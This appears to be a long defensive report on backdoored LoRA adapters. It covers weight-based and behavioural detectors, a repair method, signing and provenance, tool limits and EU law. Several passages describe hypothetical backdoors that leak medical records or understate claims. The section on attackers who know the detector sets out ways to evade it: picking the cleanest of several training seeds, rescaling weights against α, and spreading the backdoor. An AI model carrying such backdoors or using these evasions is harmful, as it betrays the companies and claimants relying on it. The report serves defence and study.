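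At a rate of one in 512, a tester would need about 1,500 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one related to the backdoor, and would then have to recognise it. The trigger was a topic and a tone instead of a fixed phrase, which probably made it harder to recover. The experiment tested only the sampling step, so it doesn't measure how often the complete scanner fails. The insurer should still be cautious about relying on the scanner, because a backdoor that responds to flood damage would also have a topic as its trigger.

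### Finding backdoors from the weights alone

Running thousands of adapters on hundreds of inputs each would be expensive for a model hub, but a weight-based detector needs only the adapter file. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) starts from the idea that a backdoor often links one trigger to one response, so it may put an unusually large share of the adapter's change to the model's weights into a single direction.

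Their detector works in four steps:

1. It takes the adapter's changes to four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in the model's 21st layer.
2. It breaks each change, BA, into its component directions and measures the strength of each one, called a singular value. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 of these for each matrix.
3. It calculates five statistics for each matrix, which makes 20 numbers in all.
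4. It enters the 20 numbers into a logistic classifier, a formula that turns a weighted sum z into a score between 0 and 1: score = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An adapter above a chosen cutoff counts as poisoned.

If σ₁ is the largest singular value and πⱼ is the share of the total that belongs to the j-th one, the five statistics are:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of the change by squaring every entry of BA, adding the squares and taking the square root
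- the concentration, E = σ₁/Σσⱼ
- the entropy, H = −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ, which is high when the strength is spread evenly
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of BA are far larger than the others.

For example, if all 16 singular values are equal, E is 0.0625 and H is 2.77. If one is 15 and the rest are 1, E rises to 0.5 and H falls to 2.05. The classifier learns from labelled adapters how much weight to give each statistic.

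Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They set up each detector with 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly, including some trained on data that was only 1% poisoned.

The test was easier than screening a real hub. Every poisoned adapter used one of two triggers, "cf" or "Important update:", and both also appeared in the set-up data. The adapters also appear to have changed only the layer that the detector examined. A typical adapter changes many layers, and an attacker can put the backdoor anywhere. The backdoors in *LoRATK*, for example, were only in the feed-forward matrices, so a detector that examines only attention matrices would miss them.

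*PEFTGuard* (2024) trains a classifier directly on adapters' parameters, without first choosing a few statistics. It also introduces PADBench, a public collection of clean and backdoored adapters for testing such detectors. The paper reports that the classifier works on ranks, attacks and adapter types that were absent from its training, and that it withstands several attacks designed to evade it. These properties would suit a hub, but the reported results come from PADBench, the developers' own collection.

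An adapter's weights can also reveal what it was trained on. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute looked for a way to find adapters made to produce child sexual abuse images without generating any. They trained 957 adapters on harmless subjects such as faces, birds and textures, and could usually identify the subject from the strongest direction each adapter added to the model's output. The method partly worked even when a trigger hid the subject. A similar test for language adapters might show whether a letter-writing adapter had learned something its description left out, but the study covered only images.

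### Why a weight test can fail on another model

Lelle's weight-based detector uses a single statistic. It measures the size of the change to each of the adapter's 196 matrices, adjusts each size for the matrix's dimensions, and calculates the standard deviation of the adjusted sizes. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

Researchers often score such detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every poisoned adapter scored lower than every clean one. Lelle got an AUC of 0 when testing STRIP, an older method from image recognition, on six adapters. STRIP adds harmless material to an input and treats unusually steady answers as suspicious, but in this test the clean adapters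 gave the steadier answers.

On the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, Lelle's weight statistic had an AUC of 1.000, meaning that all 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than all 4 clean ones. The statistic also caught every adapter that the behavioural detector had missed when no openings resembled the trigger.

On the 7-billion-weight version, the AUC fell to 0.645, meaning 49 of 76 pairs were ranked correctly. Lelle tried 18 other statistics, and the best reached only 0.697. With the cutoff set to avoid false alarms, that statistic caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters.

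Adapters' random starting values explain much of the failure. Poisoning moved an adapter's score by about four times the normal variation between clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of that variation on the larger one. There, the starting values affected the score more than the backdoor did. Adding more clean adapters to the comparison wouldn't solve this, because the scores of clean and poisoned adapters overlap.

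On Llama 3.2 1B, the statistic that had worked on the small Qwen model scored 0.556, barely better than guessing. Four others scored 1.000, but on only three clean and three poisoned adapters. If the scores were random, each statistic would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all three poisoned adapters above the clean ones, so with 19 statistics to choose from, some perfect results could be luck.

The studies also disagree about what a backdoor looks like in the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the size of the weight change was one of their weakest clues and that its concentration was a better one. Lelle found that size worked best on the small Qwen model and measures of concentration were close to useless. The adapters differed in several ways that could explain this. In one group, the trigger produced a fixed word and the weight changes were apparently in a single layer.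 In the other, the trigger changed a yes-or-no decision and the changes were spread across every layer. If the clues depend this much on how the attacker builds the backdoor, a detector built using only one kind may miss others.

Lelle's cutoff for rank-16 adapters also failed at ranks 8 and 32. It flagged nothing at rank 8 and everything, including the clean adapters, at rank 32. Setting a new cutoff for each rank fixed this on the small Qwen model, but a hub would need many cutoffs. Africa and colleagues surveyed tens of thousands of public image adapters. Fewer than half of those with a known rank were rank 16, and the rest ranged from 2 or below to 128.

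A hub might still be able to cover most of its adapters with a few detectors for its most popular base models. In the same survey, two families of image generators, FLUX and SDXL, accounted for about 87% of the adapters with a known base model. But each family includes several variants, and nobody has shown that one detector would work across all the variants in a family.

### Attackers who know about the detector

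Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't try to avoid detection. Their code is public, as Lelle's will be, so a real attacker could test an adapter with the detector, adjust it until it passes, and then upload it.

On the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, an attacker might be able to hide a poisoned adapter with little effort. The random starting point of training affects the weight statistic more than poisoning does, so the attacker could train five copies from different starting points and publish the one that looks cleanest.

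An attacker could also exploit the scaling factor α. The model applies (α/r)·BA, so halving every number in B and doubling α leaves its behaviour unchanged, but a detector that measures BA without reading α would find a change half as large. The attacker would need only a small adjustment, since Lelle's highest clean score and lowest poisoned score were about 1% apart. A detector can easily prevent this by reading α from the configuration file and including it in the calculation. Rescaling doesn't affect concentration, entropy or kurtosis.

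A backdoor spread over more directions would be harder to counter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that spreading it could also weaken it, so an attacker might have to choose between a reliable backdoor and a hidden one. They didn't test how much reliability the attacker would lose.

### How many alarms would be correct?

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if poisoned adapters are rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are poisoned, and its detector catches 85% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag 85 poisoned adapters and 999 clean ones.

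| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The detector flags 1,084 adapters, but only 85 of them, about 8%, are poisoned. A hub that deleted every flagged adapter would remove nearly 12 clean ones for each poisoned one. This example assumes a hypothetical 100 poisoned adapters. If there were only 10, fewer than 1% of the flagged adapters would be poisoned.

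For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085%. None of the published adapter-detector tests described here is large enough to show a rate that low. A detector with a false-positive rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no mistakes on n clean adapters, and that chance is still 5% when p is about 3/n. A perfect result on 50 clean adapters, like the one for each of the three base models, is therefore consistent with a false-positive rate as high as about 6%, which would mean 6,000 false alarms on this hub.

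Lelle's main test used only four clean adapters, too few for the 3/n shortcut to be accurate. By the exact calculation, the false-positive rate could be as high as 53%. Showing that the rate is below 0.085% would require testing about 3,500 clean adapters, as varied as those on the hub, with no false alarms.

The hub could run a second test on the 1,084 flagged adapters. If that test had the same accuracy and made unrelated mistakes, about 72 poisoned and 10 clean adapters would remain, so nearly 88% of the final alarms would be correct. But 28 poisoned adapters would get through instead of 15. Lelle instead flagged an adapter if either test found something, which catches more backdoors but produces more false alarms. Lelle's two scores also tended to rise and fall together, so the tests' mistakes may be related.

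### Repairing an adapter instead of rejecting it

A company with a useful but suspicious adapter could try to weaken any backdoor in it. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without knowing the trigger. The method is for backdoors that make a model answer dangerous requests, and it requires a base model the company trusts.

The method compares how the base model and the model with the adapter represent dangerous requests. In each layer of each model, it averages the internal vectors for a set of dangerous requests and subtracts the average for harmless ones. The result is called the refusal direction. In the researchers' example on Llama 3.1, a clean adapter moved this direction moderately away from the base model's, while five backdoored adapters moved it further.

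LoRA-Patch then adds a correction to each vector h in the last eight layers as the model runs:

h′ = h + 1.1·b + 0.6·o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction and o is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction perpendicular to b, both scaled to length 1. The correction doesn't change the adapter file. Preparing the correction took less than 20 seconds.

The researchers tested five kinds of backdoor on adapters trained to solve mathematics problems. The table shows the averages.

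| Base model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Maths accuracy before | Maths accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

More training on clean data hardly helped, leaving the average attack success rate on Llama 3 at 78.4%. LoRA-Patch did much better, but the attack still worked 39 to 50% of the time, which remains useful to an attacker, who can try again.

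The correction was less effective on adapters trained to answer common-sense questions, reducing attack success on Mistral only from 78.6% to 71.1%. When the attacker trained the adapter to keep the refusal direction close to the base model's, the average relative reduction in attack success fell from 56% to 22%. Stronger corrections blocked more attacks but reduced accuracy, and corrections in the early or middle layers left the model unable to solve the mathematics problems.

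The insurer would gain little from this method if its adapter understated flood damage, because an ordinary claim letter doesn't involve a refusal. A shifted refusal direction also isn't reliable evidence of a backdoor. Gloaguen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals without an attacker, so it might also shift the refusal direction.

### Adapters that are safe only on their own

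Adapters that pass a test separately may still be unsafe when combined, as Ding argued in a 2026 preprint. The detectors above examine one adapter at a time, so a company that merges adapters should repeat its tests on the merged version. Testing every combination in advance quickly becomes impractical. A library of 40 adapters has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and each of these can be merged with different weightings. A server that keeps the 40 adapters separate and uses only one for each request doesn't have this problem.

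### What can a company run today?

If the adapter is still separate from the base model, the insurer can do a useful check with existing tools. After a malware scan, it can train ten clean adapters on its own letters, using the same base model and rank but a different random starting point for each. It can then compare the weight statistics of the third-party adapter with those of the clean ones.

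If the stranger's adapter were clean and otherwise similar, it would still have a 1 in 11 chance of getting the highest score on any one statistic. It was also trained on different data, so an unusual score would be a reason to look more closely rather than proof of a backdoor. The insurer could also deploy one of the ten clean adapters instead of the stranger's.

The insurer should then test the situations where a backdoor would cost it the most. It could write pairs of claims that differ in one detail, such as the cause of damage, the repair company or the year, and compare the letters the stranger's adapter produces with those from the insurer's own adapter. If the model will have tools, the test should include them and record every action the model tries to take. The insurer could use an automatic search like Lelle's to add more possible triggers.

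False alarms matter less to the insurer than to a hub. Even if only 8% of alarms are correct, the insurer loses little by rejecting a flagged adapter and choosing another, while the hub would have to justify removing the work of hundreds of innocent people.

In the example of 100,000 adapters, a clean result would lower the chance that an adapter is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,600, assuming the detector catches 85% of the backdoors that attackers actually use. If an attacker had already adjusted the adapter to pass the same test, the chance would stay close to 1 in 1,000, and the insurer could not tell from the result which of the two cases applied.

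## What do signing, provenance records and deployment controls prevent?

A test result applies only to the exact file that the company tested. Signing and version control help the company make sure that its servers run that file and not an altered or substituted one. But if the adapter had a backdoor from the start, they don't make it safe, and the company can limit the harm only by restricting what the model can do.

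### How a signature works

Signing starts with a file's digest, a fingerprint calculated by a cryptographic hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same digest.

A digest alone doesn't show who published the file, because an attacker who replaces a file on a web page can also replace the digest printed beside it. A signature ties the digest to a person or organisation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for this, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). If PlainClaims used it for its letter-writing adapter, the process would be:

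1. PlainClaims' signing program calculates a digest for every file in the repository, including the weights, the configuration and any chat template.
2. The program lists the file names and digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret that only PlainClaims holds, and saves the signature in a separate file.
4. The insurer's program checks the signature with the matching public key, recalculates the digests from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

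If everything matches, the insurer learns that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files. Because one signature covers the whole manifest, an attacker can't keep the signed weights and swap the chat template. The insurer's program should also reject any file not in the manifest, since an added Python file could run code. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, says hubs could do the same.

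A thief who steals a private key can sign malware in its owner's name. Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, reduces this risk by replacing long-lived keys with short-lived certificates. The publisher logs in with an existing account to sign the software, and a public log records the signature. Users can then check the software against the log, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. PlainClaims could also watch the log for signatures it didn't make.

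The insurer must still decide whose signature to accept. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the signer's expected identity and the service that confirms it. Accepting any valid signature would achieve little, because attackers can sign files under their own names. But if the insurer accepts only PlainClaims' signature, the check stops an attacker who has stolen an upload token, registered an abandoned account name or swapped the file in cloud storage, unless the attacker can also sign as PlainClaims.

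### A valid signature on a poisoned adapter

If PlainClaims itself trained the adapter to understate flood damage and then signed the files, every customer's check would still succeed. The signature proves that PlainClaims published these weights and that nobody has changed them since, so it also helps ensure that customers receive the backdoor intact. It doesn't show what the model writes when a claim mentions a flood.

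An honest publisher could cause the same harm by training on a poisoned public dataset and signing the result in good faith.

CoSAI accepts that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It treats a signature as a way to attach a name to a claim, such as "I made this file", "I trained it on this dataset" or "it scored 90% on this test". If the claim is false, customers can stop trusting the signer. This deters established companies more than unknown publishers, who can quickly open a new account.

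### Signatures after merging or compression

A signature covers exact files, so it no longer matches after someone merges or compresses the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each change requires new digests and a new signature. The insurer therefore can't use PlainClaims' original signature to check a claims product that contains a merged and compressed copy of the adapter.

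CoSAI recommends that everyone who makes a new version sign it and pass on what they verified about the previous one. This works only if everyone in the chain does it. If each publisher independently had a 50% chance of signing, a file that passed through four of them would have a complete chain of signatures only one time in 16.

A signature on a model's full-precision weights doesn't cover the compressed version that people may run, a problem reflected in the title of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). An Internet-Draft by Sharif, which is not an adopted standard, proposes that publishers sign both sets of weights. But two signatures don't prove that one file came from the other. Someone else could check that by repeating the compression and comparing digests, provided the software produces exactly the same file every time.

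### Who signs, and who checks?

Signing tools for models are recent. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of OpenSSF's software in April 2025. Nvidia has used the format to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's Kaggle has also integrated it, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Nobody seems to have published the share of public adapters that carry a signature, and hobbyists have less reason to sign their work than a large publisher like Nvidia.

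Checking signatures has made less progress than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on clusters of servers. A cluster can automatically refuse to start a program without a valid signature. But KServe usually downloads the model's weights after this check, so operators have to arrange a separate one for the weights. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed building that check into the component that downloads them. The proposal was still under review in July 2026, when he wrote the paper.

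The check can be quick. In Kliukovkin's benchmark, calculating the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while reading the whole model again afterwards added up to 53%. Even a processor that handled only 200 MB per second would calculate the digest of the 84 MB adapter from the earlier example in under half a second.

If the server checks a file and loads it later, another program on the same machine might change it in between. CoSAI therefore recommends checking the file after the download and again just before the model is loaded into memory.

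### Records of how an adapter was made

A digest identifies an adapter, but the insurer also needs to know how PlainClaims made it. Software developers have a framework for such records called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grades how much a user can trust the record of how a program was built. Its build levels don't mention adapters, but applied to adapter training they would mean roughly this:

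- **Level 1:** The publisher supplies a record of how it trained the adapter.
- **Level 2:** A hosted training service creates and signs the record, so the publisher can't simply edit it.
- **Level 3:** The service also isolates training jobs from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach.

At level 1, PlainClaims could leave the poisoned examples out of the record. At level 3, it would have to break into the service to do that. But it could still give the service a poisoned dataset, and the record would correctly list that dataset's digest. The record becomes useful when somebody examines the data it lists.

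A useful record for an adapter would contain at least these entries:

| Entry | What to record | How it helps a company |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, exact version and digest | The company can load the adapter on the right model |
| Training data | Source and digest of each dataset, including generated examples | It can search the data and find affected adapters if a dataset proves to be poisoned |
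| Training settings | Rank, α, learning rate, software versions and random seed | It can try to repeat the training |
| Evaluation | Who tested the adapter, with which prompts, tools and chat template | It can judge whether the tests cover its own use |
| Signer | Who vouches for each entry, and when | It knows whom to ask and whom to stop trusting |

The evaluator, preferably someone other than the publisher, should sign the result separately. The result should include the digests of both the adapter and the base model, because it applies only to that combination.

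When the OpenSSF format came out in June 2025, it didn't have standard fields for most of this information. Maruseac and colleagues listed training data sources and the hardware used among the details they hoped to add. At the most advanced stage CoSAI describes, a company's software would read such records and enforce rules automatically, for example by refusing any model trained on a dataset the company hasn't approved.

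### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI version also lists base models, datasets, licences and known limitations. These lists are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If a researcher exposed the PlainClaims backdoor, a company with complete lists could search them for the adapter's digest and find every affected product, instead of asking each supplier.

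Most public models don't come with enough information to fill in such a list. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool from OWASP, a software-security organisation, to generate lists for 97,940 models. The required fields were always complete, but they cover only the basic structure needed to identify a model. Entries about limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were often weak or missing.

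The researchers made the lists themselves from public information, so their study doesn't show how many publishers provide such lists or how many companies use them. The study also left out models with 100 downloads or fewer, which made up about 97% of the hub and may have even less documentation.

Information can also be lost further down the supply chain. Jewitt and colleagues found that, among applications using models that included the licence text and copyright notice, only 5.75% had kept the notice. They point out that the standards for AI bills of materials specify what to record but assume that the information exists. One way to collect it is to build the bill of materials during training, as Erfan and colleagues' AIBoMGen does. The system records the datasets, software environment and digests, then signs the result.

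### Fixed versions and private registries

The insurer can pin the adapter without waiting for PlainClaims to sign anything. To do this, it calculates the digest of the copy it tested and sets its servers to refuse any other file. Pinning works for every adapter on a hub today, and it stops the publisher or an attacker from silently replacing the adapter later. It doesn't show that the first copy was genuine or safe, and it also delays the publisher's corrections.

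The insurer should pin the digest rather than a label such as "latest" or "v1.2", because a repository's owner can move a label to another file.

If servers download only from a private registry, the company's own store of approved files, a renamed account or deleted repository on the public hub can't affect them. But anyone who can change both the files in the registry and the approved digests can still replace an adapter everywhere, so the insurer should let very few people change either.

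Storing models as container images, the standard packages for server software, can also make them start faster. Kliukovkin found that starting another copy of a 140 GB model took 11.7 seconds when the machine already had the image, but 40.7 minutes when the model had to be downloaded from ordinary cloud storage. The first delivery of an image took up to twice as long as a plain download. Storing an 84 MB adapter this way would save far less time, but a model with an adapter merged into it can be as large as the one tested.

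The registry can also refuse pickle files and repository code. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle as an example of a rule a company could enforce alongside signatures. The ban stops malicious code in weights files, but not backdoors in the weights.

### Red Hat's configuration

Red Hat published a checklist in September 2026 for companies that serve adapters with vLLM. Red Hat sells the platform and security products that the checklist recommends, but a company could apply most of the controls with other software.

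| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pin adapters by digest in a private registry | Silent replacement of an approved adapter | A backdoor in the approved version |
| Load approved adapters only at start-up | Someone adding an adapter to a running server | A bad choice of approved adapter |
| Block any deployment that turns on runtime loading | Mistakes such as copying a test configuration | Attacks that don't need that setting |
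| Accept connections only from the company's gateway | Direct requests from a hacked program elsewhere on the network | Harmful requests that come through the gateway |

Two parts of the printed configuration are weaker than Red Hat's description. The example start-up command, described in a comment as "digest-pinned", gives vLLM a folder whose name includes a version number. Using a folder name doesn't verify the file inside, so another program would have to compare the file's digest with the expected one. Red Hat also writes that its network policy blocks outgoing email and web requests, but the only policy it prints restricts incoming connections. A company that copied the example would need to add a rule for outgoing traffic.

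### Tests before an adapter goes live

Red Hat also recommends testing each adapter with prompts that should not trigger tool use and prompts that look confidential. The insurer could write ten fake claims with fake medical records, connect the model to a fake mailbox and reject the adapter if the model sends anything to an unexpected address.

If a backdoor leaked data from 30% of such claims, the chance that none of the ten would reveal it would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. This test would probably have caught the drug-company adapter, but it would miss a backdoor that reacted only to one claimant's name.

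### Limits on tools and outgoing traffic

When nobody can fully verify an adapter, the most useful control is a limit on what the model's software can do. The company can enforce this limit without knowing the trigger or finding the backdoor in the weights. It only has to decide whether an action is allowed, and a program can, for example, check an email address against a list with certainty.

Red Hat also argues for monitoring the model's actions. Weight-based detectors have caught some backdoors, so Red Hat's claim that examining the weights reveals nothing is overstated.

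The limits have to apply to the right program, because the software that sends the email is separate from the server that runs the model. That server usually needs no internet access once it has loaded the weights, and blocking its outgoing connections stops malware in a model file from contacting its owner. This wouldn't have protected the drug company, because the email tool could run on another machine and send the data through the company's own mail server, which would look like normal email to a firewall.

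The insurer therefore needs a rule in the email tool. The tool could send letters only to the address on the claimant's file and require an employee's approval for anything else. Each approval takes time, and an employee who sees hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them, so the rule should let routine letters go out without approval.

Even a strict rule does not prevent every leak. An attacker who files a claim could still receive another customer's data in an otherwise ordinary letter to an approved address. The tool could reduce that risk by giving the model access to only one claim at a time.

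Tool limits also don't help when the letter itself is harmful. The adapter is meant to write to claimants, so it can understate flood damage without taking any forbidden action. The insurer could have ordinary software calculate the payment and reject any letter with a different figure.

### Channels controlled by a platform owner

Apple controlled adapters for the language model built into its devices more tightly than an open hub does. Members of its developer programme could train adapters and test them locally, but they had to request permission before shipping one in an app, according to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*. Users received the adapter through the app, so they didn't have to choose a file from a stranger.

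Requiring permission let Apple control who could distribute adapters, but it didn't prove that an adapter behaved well. Apple instructed developers to evaluate quality and safety themselves.

Each adapter also worked with only one version of Apple's model, so developers had to retrain their adapters when the model changed. This restriction prevented adapters from being used with the wrong model version without anyone noticing, as can happen with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but made updates slower and more expensive.

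Apple has ended support for custom adapters, starting with version 27 of its operating systems. It confirmed this in a reply to alex_und3r in *Adapter Problem*, a developer-forum thread. Its existing training toolkit doesn't work with that version. In another thread, *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer whose apps already used adapters asked for a new toolkit and learned that there wouldn't be one. A platform owner that controls the only channel can close it for everyone, including developers who followed the rules.

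The closure also doesn't keep weights from unknown third parties out of apps, because Apple now promotes software that lets developers use thousands of models from a community on Hugging Face.

Developers need Microsoft's authorisation to use Phi Silica, the small language model on some Windows computers. Microsoft also keeps apps out of its store if they use the model's adapter feature, because the feature is experimental. But the documentation doesn't describe a separate approval for each adapter, and the sample code in Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* shows that an app can load one from any safetensors file on the computer.

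A platform owner can block a malicious developer from reaching new users on all the devices the platform controls. This is harder on an open hub, where anyone can copy a file. But platform control also means that fewer people can contribute and one company decides which uses are acceptable. The insurer can get much of the security benefit without giving a platform owner that power by keeping its own list of approved adapters.

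### Training an adapter in-house

The insurer could avoid third-party adapters by training its own. It would then know who ran the training and could keep a full record from the start. Apple estimates that an adapter needs 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. Microsoft says the average training job for Phi Silica takes 45 to 60 minutes. For many companies, writing and checking the examples will take much longer than the training.

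In-house training still leaves risks from the base model, the training software and the people who supply the data. A contractor could poison the letters used for training, and training on harmless examples could weaken the model's refusals. Microsoft warns that a model tuned on narrow data may get worse at other subjects and that a poorly tuned one may repeat its training data.

If the insurer trains on real claims, it should first remove names and medical details. It should also pin and test its own adapter, and give it no more access to tools than it would give an adapter from a stranger.

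## Who is responsible when a third-party adapter causes harm?

Suppose the insurer is based in the European Union and uses the PlainClaims adapter with Llama 3.1 8B to run a claims assistant for customers in its phone app. Like the adapter in the drug-company demonstration, this one has a hidden behaviour, which makes the assistant email a claimant's medical records to a stranger. Under EU law, the insurer would probably bear most of the responsibility, because it chose the adapter, sells the service under its own name and holds the claimant's data.

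### The leaked records

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, deals with the leak most directly. The insurer decides why and how it uses claimants' data, which makes it the "controller". It must keep the data secure, report a serious leak to the authorities and compensate people harmed by a breach of the rules. To avoid paying compensation, it has to prove that it was in no way responsible. That would be hard for an insurer that gave a stranger's untested adapter access to medical records and an email tool.

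The cloud host is normally a "processor", which handles data on the insurer's instructions. It has its own security duties, but if it met them and ran the weights the insurer specified, it would owe the claimant little.

If PlainClaims planted the behaviour deliberately, its owner could face criminal charges and a claim for damages under national law, but someone would have to identify the owner first.

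### When does an adapter make a company a model provider?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. A provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that changes a model can become the provider of the changed version.

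The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how it interprets providers' duties in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight for each token of training text. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Suppose PlainClaims trained its adapter on 5,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each and went through them three times, for 15 million tokens in all.

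- Original model: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- Adapter: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10⁶) = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

Training the adapter took about a millionth of the computation used to train the original model, so PlainClaims would have to repeat it about 333,000 times to reach the threshold. A millionth is an overestimate, because LoRA skips part of the calculation for the frozen weights.

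Some companies can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that they should instead use a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". Even the lower figure is about 46,000 times the computation used to train the adapter. The insurer did no training, and merging the adapter would take trivial computation.

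The threshold is meant to identify changes that significantly affect a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It's a poor guide to whether an adapter is safe, because a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough to create a backdoor. A company that crossed the threshold would have to document only its changes and the new training data.

The one-third rule comes from the Commission's guidelines, which interpret the Act but aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company with an ordinary adapter can reasonably rely on them for now.

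### What does the base model's developer owe?

Meta's duties as a provider concern the model it released. The documentation it gives other companies should cover the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and the kind of data it was trained on. These duties don't require Meta to check adapters that third parties make later.

An open-source model is exempt from the documentation duties if its licence allows anyone to use, change and share it, the developer doesn't charge for it, and the weights and details of the architecture are public. A licence that restricts certain users or uses may not qualify. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and no developer is exempt from the copyright policy or the training-data summary.

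The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### High-risk systems

The AI Act has stricter rules for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services, including software that assesses risks or sets prices for life and health insurance. These rules probably don't apply to an assistant that only drafts letters about flood claims, but they would apply to the insurer if it used the same model to price health policies.

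Article 15 of the Act is especially relevant to adapters because it requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and pre-trained components. If the insurer bought a high-risk system from a supplier and substantially modified it with an adapter, the insurer would take over the supplier's duties as provider.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers for the information and help it needs. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. PlainClaims could probably use this exemption. The insurer would then have to meet the full requirements without any right to see how PlainClaims trained the adapter.

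These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to move the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### Security duties for the app

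The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold or supplied commercially in the EU. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the law covers a phone app that customers install, but generally not a web application that they use only through a browser. The law therefore covers the insurer's app, along with the remote software the insurer developed to make the app work. If the insurer had put the same assistant on its website instead, the law probably wouldn't apply.

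The insurer counts as the manufacturer of the whole app, including the parts made by third parties. It must exercise "due diligence" over those parts, even the free ones. The Act suggests four checks, and a manufacturer should use one or more of them, depending on the risk. Most of these checks would reveal little about a backdoored adapter.

| Suggested check | What it would reveal about the PlainClaims adapter |
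|---|---|
| Look for the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules | Nothing, since a hobbyist's free adapter is unlikely to have one |
| Look at the history of security updates | Whether the author maintains it, though an update could also introduce the backdoor |
| Search databases of known vulnerabilities | Nothing, if nobody has discovered the backdoor |
| Run extra security tests | Possibly the backdoor, if the tests happen to trigger it |

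Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026. If attackers are exploiting a weakness in its app, the insurer must notify the national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must normally also tell whoever maintains the faulty component, who in this case could be the attacker. The Commission's guidance makes an exception when the manufacturer can confirm that the maintainer already knows about the problem, as a maintainer who had planted a backdoor would.

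### Are weights software?

Lawyers could argue about whether an adapter's weights count as software under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act defines software as the part of a system "which consists of computer code". The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), describes code as instructions written for a processor or in a programming language. A safetensors file of adapter weights contains neither kind of instruction. The Commission has since replaced the draft, and neither version is binding.

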